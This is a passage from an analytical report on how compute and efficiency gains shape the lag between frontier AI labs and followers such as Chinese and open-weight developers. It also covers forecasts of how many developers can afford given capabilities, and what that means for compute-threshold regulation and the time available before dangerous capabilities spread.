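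If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10x a year, a developer whose chips are 2.3 to 4.5 times slower waits four to eight months longer to reach that capability than one with the same number of B200s. If it falls 3x a year, the wait is nine to sixteen months. Older chips are therefore a serious handicap for developers competing at the frontier, but only delay those trying to match capabilities others have already achieved.

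There is little room to shorten number formats below 4 bits, because a 2-bit number has only four possible values. Future chip generations will have to gain more from memory, links and manufacturing. Huawei is trying to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 system joins 384 Ascend chips, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) used DeepSeek's published methods for the H800 as a reference for running the same models on that system.

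## How far behind developers with less compute are

A follower may rely on published techniques, free data, another model's answers or well-tuned software. Their combined effect is reflected in its *lag*, which is how long after a leading developer it reaches a given level of performance. Recent estimates for the best Chinese and open-weight models range from under two months to about eight months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same techniques would be roughly seven to eleven months behind, so followers probably get somewhat more out of their compute than leaders do.

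### How researchers measure the lag

Raschka measures the lag by counting back from the day a model's parameters became public to the first day that a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a developer falls another day behind each day until it releases a better model.

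By the same method, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days, so the lag has no obvious trend. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind, although Amazon presumably has far more compute than Moonshot, so limited compute is only one reason for a lag.

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the leading model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch found the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag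 to six months.

The average gap in score over the same period was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, so 8 points equals about seven months of progress at that rate.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025 and treats scores within one point as equal. The longest lag was 14 months and ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

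The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public. It used a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both from the full table of results. By this measure, V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

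Two other estimates cover particular models or skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), compares Kimi K3 with the American models just above and below it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the lag only in cybersecurity skills, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

| Source | Follower | Lag |
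| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months on Epoch's index |
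| Barry | Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which tends to make it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind US models in June 2026, a record low (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Stanford's 2026 AI Index put Anthropic's lead at 2.7% in March and stated that the national gap "has effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026).

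Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising, and scores rise slowly near the top of a test. In CAISI's evaluation, V4-Pro came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, where both models scored at least 96%. On the cybersecurity test, V4-Pro scored about 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

### The lag to expect if everyone had the same techniques

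A simple calculation helps to interpret these figures. It is original and rough, not a published result.

Suppose the leader's training compute grows by a factor of g each year, and shared efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for any capability by a factor of a. The leader's effective compute then grows by g × a a year. A follower with the same techniques but only 1/G of the compute has as much effective compute as the leader had L years ago, where

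(g × a)^L = G

Taking logarithms gives

L = ln G / ln(g × a)

With G = 10, g = 4 and a = 3, L is 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If the measured lag M (in years) is shorter than this, the follower must be getting more performance from each FLOP than the leader, by a factor of

G / (g × a)^M

A six-month lag implies that the follower is about 2.9 times as efficient, and a three-month lag implies about 5.4 times. This advantage includes anything that gives the follower more performance for the same compute, such as distillation.

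The inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, which is growth of about 3.9x a year. But it estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, which is growth of about 1.6x a year from GPT-4. Epoch's best guess for *a*, 10x a year, is more recent than the 3x baseline and includes post-training. The table shows how much these differences matter when G = 10.

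| Compute growth (g) | Efficiency gain (a) | Expected lag | Advantage implied by a 6-month lag | Advantage implied by a 3-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | 3x | 11 months | 2.9x | 5.4x |
| 4x | 6x | 9 months | 2.0x | 4.5x |
| 4x | 10x | 7.5 months | 1.6x | 4.0x |
| 4x | 25x | 6 months | none | 3.2x |
| 1.6x | 10x | 10 months | 2.5x | 5.0x |

If efficiency improves 25x a year, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be six months behind even without any other advantage. Faster efficiency gains alone can't explain a three-month lag, because efficiency would have to improve 2,500x a year, far above even Scher's estimate of 60x. Scher's estimate also deliberately includes distilled models, so using it here would count part of the followers' advantage as part of the rate that everyone supposedly shares.

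A smaller compute gap could also explain a short lag. Parrack estimated that one leading American developer had about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If g = 4 and a = 10, the expected lag for a gap of that size is only four months.

Z.ai is a better test case than most developers because it publishes its spending in its accounts. Its GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on Epoch's index in April 2026, nearly the same as the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much as Z.ai on R&D compute in the latest comparable figures. With g = 4 and G = 23, the expected lag is 15 months if a is 3 and 10 months if a is 10. The actual lag was only eight months, so Z.ai seems to have been between 2.0 and 4.4 times as efficient as OpenAI. The spending figures are mostly from before either company trained these models, so the true gap could be larger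 or smaller.

### The visit to Chinese laboratories

Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View reached a higher estimate after a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026) is a Chinese translation of their essay. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that China has about an eighth as much AI compute in use as the United States, and that about half of China's compute serves customers. On these estimates, Chinese developers had about as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American developers had in mid-2023.

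Azhar and Petrovic reason from this that Chinese models should be at least two years behind. They put the actual lag at six to eight months and conclude that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

Azhar and Petrovic's two-year prediction assumes that training efficiency stays roughly constant (a = 1). But Chinese developers in 2025 didn't have to use the training methods of 2023. If everyone's efficiency improves 3x a year and g is 4, an eightfold compute gap produces a lag of ten months. The observed lag of six to eight months then implies that Chinese developers have an efficiency advantage of only 1.5x to 2.3x. Doubling the gap to 16, to allow for the Chinese chips that serve customers, raises the implied advantage to between 3.1x and 4.6x, but a gap of 16 is too large because American companies also use many of their chips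 to serve customers. Much of the efficiency that Azhar and Petrovic credit to Chinese developers is probably progress that American developers share.

A country's total chip supply is also a poor guide to how much compute any one model gets, since a country short of chips can still concentrate them on a few training runs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than individual training runs. China's best model could therefore be only a short time behind even if the country is severely short of chips for experiments and for serving customers.

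### What can make the lag misleading

Estimates of the gap differ by months depending on the benchmarks used. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4-Pro matched American models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one test, GPQA, so the disagreement seems to come from which tests each side used. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. On its private programming test, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

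Coding tests make followers look especially close to the frontier. Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. scaling01 calculates that short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Using the same tests for every year also causes problems because, as SemiAnalysis points out, every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

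Leading developers may also have reached a score long before they released a model that shows it. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April for selected partners, and released the similarly capable Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A rival that matched Fable 5 that day would have had no lag by Raschka's method, but would have reached that level three and a half months after Anthropic's staff had a similar model. According to eWeek, Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has warned that the gap might be widening for this reason. Safety testing also delays releases, and scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough testing could add a month to the true gap.

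Another weakness of efficiency estimates is that most closed developers don't disclose their training compute. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about 1/11 of the compute, and scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 1/86. Moonshot looks about eight times as efficient in the second comparison as in the first, and the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are both speculative.

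Comparing two open-weight models avoids some of this guesswork. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other in 2025, and each took a little under 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Alibaba's model scored 5 points higher, equal to about four months of progress at the frontier. But the error ranges overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

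All these lags measure how long ago the leaders had the follower's present abilities, not how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present ones. In July, scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and predicted that one would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview was announced. The steeper trend for Moonshot's models gave 23 December 2026, eight and a half months after the announcement.

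Moonshot seems to have reached about the level of Mythos Preview slightly sooner, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on Raschka's index. That index differs from the one scaling01 used, so this isn't a strict test of the forecast. Almost seven months had passed since April, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind by the backward-looking measure. Moonshot's best model had been weaker than Fable 5 from July until November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro passed both Fable 5 and a level that Anthropic had reached in September.

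The next lag could easily be longer. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### Whether efficiency can close a tenfold gap

In an April 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho concluded that developers probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage at the frontier. Of the ways of catching up that Ho considered, only distillation clearly favours developers who are behind. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks the gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

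The lag calculation fits this verdict. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to be ten times as efficient to match the leader. A lag of three to six months implies an efficiency advantage of about 1.6x to 5.4x across the assumptions in the table, except in the row with a 25x yearly gain, where a six-month lag implies no advantage. Ho also thinks the lag has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has. This is consistent with the formula, in which the lag L stays constant if G, g and a do.

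Ho doesn't rule out that followers could close the gap, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, though reasoning models came from OpenAI.

The best argument that Ho is too pessimistic is that Chinese developers build on each other's work. Azhar and Petrovic describe companies that compete fiercely but still publish their methods and adopt each other's. Latent attention spread from DeepSeek to Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group within about a year. Several of the laboratories accept a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. Ten such changes would improve efficiency about sixfold if they didn't interfere with each other, and a company could take most of them from other companies' papers. A Chinese company with a tenth of an American leader's compute might therefore benefit from the discoveries of dozens of developers as well as its own.

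Some trends support this more optimistic view. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 if recent progress continues. Developers behind the frontier may also be able to win customers without reaching it. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that several Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the American models' cost.

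However, American developers can read the same papers, so an open ecosystem gives its members an advantage only until the Americans adopt the methods. On Epoch's broader index, scaling01's trend lines never cross. Epoch found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, so the lag hasn't shrunk. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also argues that neither DeepSeek's models nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently. That goes a little too far given Z.ai's results, but Ho's conclusion fits the measurements better than the claim that efficiency has made compute unimportant.

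### Start-ups, universities and newcomers

Developers with less compute than the best-known Chinese companies tend to reach the same capabilities later, though few people have measured how much later. Mistral AI, a French start-up that Ho counts as relatively compute-poor, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. The model scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, a level that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed about eight months earlier. The lag could be much longer, because the lower end of the error range for Medium 3's score is about the score of the original GPT-4.

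The main training run for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the estimate for GPT-5. With g = 4, that gap should produce a lag of 13 months if a is 10 and 20 months if a is 3. Scores on the science test GPQA suggest a similar lag. Olmo 3.1 scored 58% at the end of 2025, between the 50% of GPT-4o from May 2024 and the 62% of a student model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. These scores put it 11 to 19 months behind, assuming the three teams ran the test in similar ways. Olmo 3.1 did much better in mathematics.

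Academics can catch up faster when the leader's training run is small. The university team behind RoseTTAFold came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and DeepMind had used only about twice as much compute as that team. Language models are much harder for academics to match. Four H100s running for a year at 35% of their peak speed provide about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/1,500 of the estimate for GPT-5. By the same formula, an academic who trained a model from scratch on those chips would be two to three years behind.

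Companies from outside the AI industry can also build competitive models if they have enough money. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes how Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The phone maker Xiaomi launched its first models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that OpenRouter handled. These figures measure popularity, which depends on price as well as ability, so they don't show how far behind the frontier either company is. Both companies are very large, so their success is little evidence of what a small start-up could do.

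A small developer can avoid most of its own lag by starting from someone else's model. The American start-up Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to Azhar and Petrovic. A developer that does this starts only as far behind as the best open-weight model, which was about three months behind in December 2026. It still needs enough hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s even at 4 bits per parameter, so a university group with four GPUs would have to rent more or choose a smaller and weaker model.

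## How the assumption changes forecasts of the number of capable developers

Forecasters who agree on what it costs to train a given model today can still disagree a thousandfold about how many developers will be able to afford it in three years, because they expect different shares of each year's efficiency gain to reach developers outside the leading companies.

### Who can pay

A simple model shows how this happens. (The numbers are invented, and it isn't a published forecast.) Suppose the cost K of reaching a fixed capability falls each year by a factor h, because chips get cheaper, and by a further factor a, the efficiency gain that actually reaches the developers in question. After t years the cost is

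K(t) = K(0) / (h × a)^t

If the number of developers able to pay, N, is inversely proportional to the cost, then

N(t) = N(0) × (h × a)^t

Say ten developers can afford the capability today, at $100 million, and h is 1.3, about the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar. After three years:

| Efficiency gain that reaches them (a) | Cost | Developers able to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (none) | $46 million | 22 |
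| 3 | $1.7 million | 590 |
| 20 | $5,700 | 176,000 |

The middle row uses the 3x baseline and the bottom row uses Scher's forecast for catch-up progress. The bottom row's figure of 176,000 is more than the number of AI developers in the world, so it means that training cost no longer excludes anyone who seriously wants to try.

Delaying efficiency gains reduces the number of capable developers less than permanently slowing them does. If gains of 3x a year arrive a year late, about 200 developers can afford the training after three years, compared with 590 without the delay, and the number then keeps growing as fast as before. If secrecy instead holds the gains to 1.7x a year, only about 110 can afford it, and the shortfall widens every year.

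### What limits the number in practice

Developers need skilled staff and data as well as money. Zeki Data tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers, enough to give each of 590 developers a team of about 35, but most of them aren't looking for a new job. A team copying a known method can be smaller than the one that invented it, but it still needs people who can keep a large training run from failing. Developers also have to pay for the expert data used to teach models the newest skills, although public text is free.

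A developer also has to run the model after training it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that as training gets cheaper and more model weights become free to download, running models becomes the main continuing cost of AI. The 18 H100s needed to hold one copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $315,000 a year at $2 per GPU-hour, and one copy can serve only a limited number of users.

The strongest limit may be that few developers want to build such a model when they can download one, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Governments may be an exception, since some want a model that no foreign company controls. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that in 2026 a developer could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model whose training had cost tens of millions three years earlier. It concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model, though not the frontier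 one.

The number of developers that train a model from scratch could stay in the dozens while thousands of others have the same capability through open weights. The number training from scratch matters for forecasting competition between developers, but the number with access through open weights matters more for forecasting misuse.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe the general case in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, performance p depends on investment i through two functions:

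p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. As both improve, the investment i needed for a fixed performance p falls (the access effect), and the performance p achieved with a fixed investment i rises (the performance effect). A large company reaches a new capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual. By then the large company has more advanced capabilities.

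GPT-3 is an example of both effects. It cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. In 2023, OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4. More developers could afford to train a model as capable as GPT-3, but the best model was further beyond their budgets than before.

Whether the access effect or the performance effect matters more depends on how performance turns into usefulness. The access effect dominates where usefulness has a ceiling. An application that recognises a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from a better grasp of rare words, so developers with smaller budgets catch up with the leader and stay level. The performance effect dominates where a model is nearly useless until it passes some threshold, because the largest investors pass it first and have the market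 to themselves for a while. It also dominates in direct contests such as financial trading and lawsuits, where having a slightly better model can bring most of the reward.

Epoch AI argues that distillation mostly produces an access effect, whereas DeepSeek-V3's methods, such as latent attention, should improve performance even in the largest runs. Methods that improve the largest runs give leading developers a reason to spend more, because each dollar buys more capability. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which the cost of a frontier run rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to at least $18 billion in 2030, while the cost of reaching the previous frontier from an open-weight base falls to around $5 million.

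### Whether small developers end up close to large ones

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if their spending keeps growing exponentially. (Hans Gundlach also led the study of LSTMs and transformers.) They compare a leader with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on training every year, forever. Both follow the same scaling law:

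L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Both developers start with about 10^20 FLOP. They benefit equally from better chips (1.4x a year) and better algorithms (2.8x a year), but the leader also increases its spending by about 3.6x a year.

These assumptions give the following results, where removable loss is the part above 1.7:

| Years | Leader's spending | Small developer's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Difference |
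| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years. After that, the leader has so little removable loss left that even enormous spending reduces it only slightly, while cheap improvements keep helping the small developer.

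The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With the flatter curve that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, the peak comes after about nine years instead of three. The result also depends on whether the small developer gets the better algorithms. If it got only the better chips, the difference after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. *Meek Models* assumes that efficiency gains reach small developers, so it doesn't settle whether they do.

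The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro. This is better evidence of what customers can buy than of what small developers can train. When the researchers used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, the performance gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

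The paper also raises three objections. First, the scaling law describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text, which can teach it only so much. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach skills that aren't in the text, so the ceiling might not apply. Second, a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, few tokens require arithmetic, so a model's skill at it barely affects the average. Third, in a contest, an opponent with more compute can search for situations that the weaker model handles badly.

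### Capabilities with and without a ceiling

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, narrows the claim considerably. It proves that small developers eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. They generally don't catch up on measures without a limit, unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That double logarithm rises by only 0.4 when compute goes from 10^20 to 10^30 FLOP.

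The same ability can fall on either side of this line. Suppose a model makes a mistake on a fraction ε of the steps in a task, and one mistake ruins the task. The longest task that it finishes half the time has about

n = 0.69 / ε

steps. If the leader's error rate is 0.1% and the small developer's is 1%, their success rates on a single step are 99.9% and 99%, which look almost the same. But the leader's model can handle tasks of about 690 steps and the other only about 69. A programmer who checks every step would hardly notice the difference between the two models, while one who hands over a whole project would notice it immediately.

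Fogelson and colleagues think many dangerous capabilities have something like a ceiling. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, a better model may add little to the danger. Other quantities, such as how many targets an attacker can hit at once, have no obvious limit. The researchers acknowledge that private techniques could greatly slow other developers in catching up, and that the leaders may pull further ahead before the gap starts to close.

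*Meek Models* and Pilz, Heim and Brown both predict that the number of developers who can reach a fixed capability will grow, so their disagreement hardly matters for that count. It does matter for how well everyone else can be defended afterwards. Leaders who stay far ahead may be able to use their stronger models to defend others against weaker ones, but this gets harder if small developers nearly catch up.

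### Counting models by their compute

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They project the total compute used for training each year, then assume what share of it goes to the largest run. If that share is 5%, for instance, up to 20 developers could each train a model of that size. They expect the number of developers at the largest scale to grow.

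This is a reasonable way to predict how many models a compute-based rule will cover, but it doesn't predict how many will be as capable as today's 10^25-FLOP models, because it leaves out any that get there with less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training fell just under that threshold, was about as capable as GPT-5 by CAISI's measure, although GPT-5 took an estimated seven times as much compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would need only 3.7 × 10^23 by 2028, and the final run would cost between $450,000 and $2.1 million at the rental prices used throughout this report. The forecast would miss every developer that reached the capability this way. It can also overstate the number of developers, because one company often trains several large models.

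The forecast provides a rough check on the assumption that the number of developers is inversely proportional to cost. Kumar and Manning expect 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP, so lowering the threshold tenfold only slightly more than doubles the number of models, whereas the assumption implies a tenfold increase. If the number of developers responded to cost that weakly, the three answers in the first example would be about 13, 40 and 280 instead of 22, 590 and 176,000. The true figures could be higher, since there may be many more organisations with small budgets than the pattern among very large models suggests. Even with this weaker response to cost, the choice of *a* changes the answer more than twentyfold.

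### Rules based on compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic" risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass this threshold within months, and that the European Commission hadn't committed to changing it. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began in August. At Kumar and Manning's median, there would eventually be more than four models above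 the threshold for each employee.

Raising the threshold makes sense if the rule is meant to cover the frontier. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small office could handle. But the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability keeps falling, so a rule meant to cover that capability has to lower its threshold, and a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

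How fast the second kind of threshold has to fall depends on a. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and chips don't improve:

| Efficiency gain (a) | Compute needed after three years | Time until eight H100s could train it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10^26 FLOP | Never |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.4 years |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.4 years |

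Inspectors can watch a few huge data centres indefinitely in the top row, but they soon have to find single servers in the bottom row. *The Closing Window* argues that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer GPU were enough, and that governments would also need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that detecting hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds drop.

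Distillation and fine-tuning weaken compute thresholds sooner than improvements in algorithms do. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and developers who reuse or distil existing models may stay below a threshold. A rule based only on the size of each training run would miss much of this activity, even if algorithms stopped improving.

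### How much time caution can buy

Pilz, Heim and Brown define the *critical period* as the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless users. Governments can use this time to test models, strengthen computer networks or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. If the leading developer publishes the parameters of a model with the capability, the period ends at once. If it keeps the model private, the period still ends, because others will eventually be able to train their own. This is true even if the leading developer correctly decides that the model is uncontrollable and never deploys it.

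The cost model gives the length of this period for a developer whose budget stays at 1/G of what the leader spent:

T = ln G / ln(h × a)

| Efficiency gain (a) | Wait with a tenth of the budget | Wait with a hundredth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.8 years | 17.5 years |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 8 months | 17 months |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude from the similar "governance window" in their model that a safety-minded developer gets longer to study a powerful system before others have one if it invests much more than anyone else. On the figures here, outspending followers by another factor of ten adds 1.7 years if a is 3, but only eight months if a is 20. But the extra spending also means that the dangerous system exists sooner than it otherwise would.

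A company that holds back alone may gain nothing, because if a rival has the same budget, G is 1 and T is zero. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly said that the whole industry must slow down, and wants an exemption from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). If all the richest developers took part, the time gained would depend on the largest budget among the developers that stayed out.

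A slowdown could also reduce *a*, since followers would have fewer new methods and outputs to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in a scenario where diffusion initially accounts for about 81% of the follower's progress, a figure derived from the scenario's other assumptions, not from measurement. If the same share of a 3x yearly gain came from the leaders and disappeared when they slowed down, *a* would fall to about 1.2, and a developer with a tenth of the budget would wait about five years instead of 1.7. If followers find most of their gains themselves or get them from each other, the wait would barely change.
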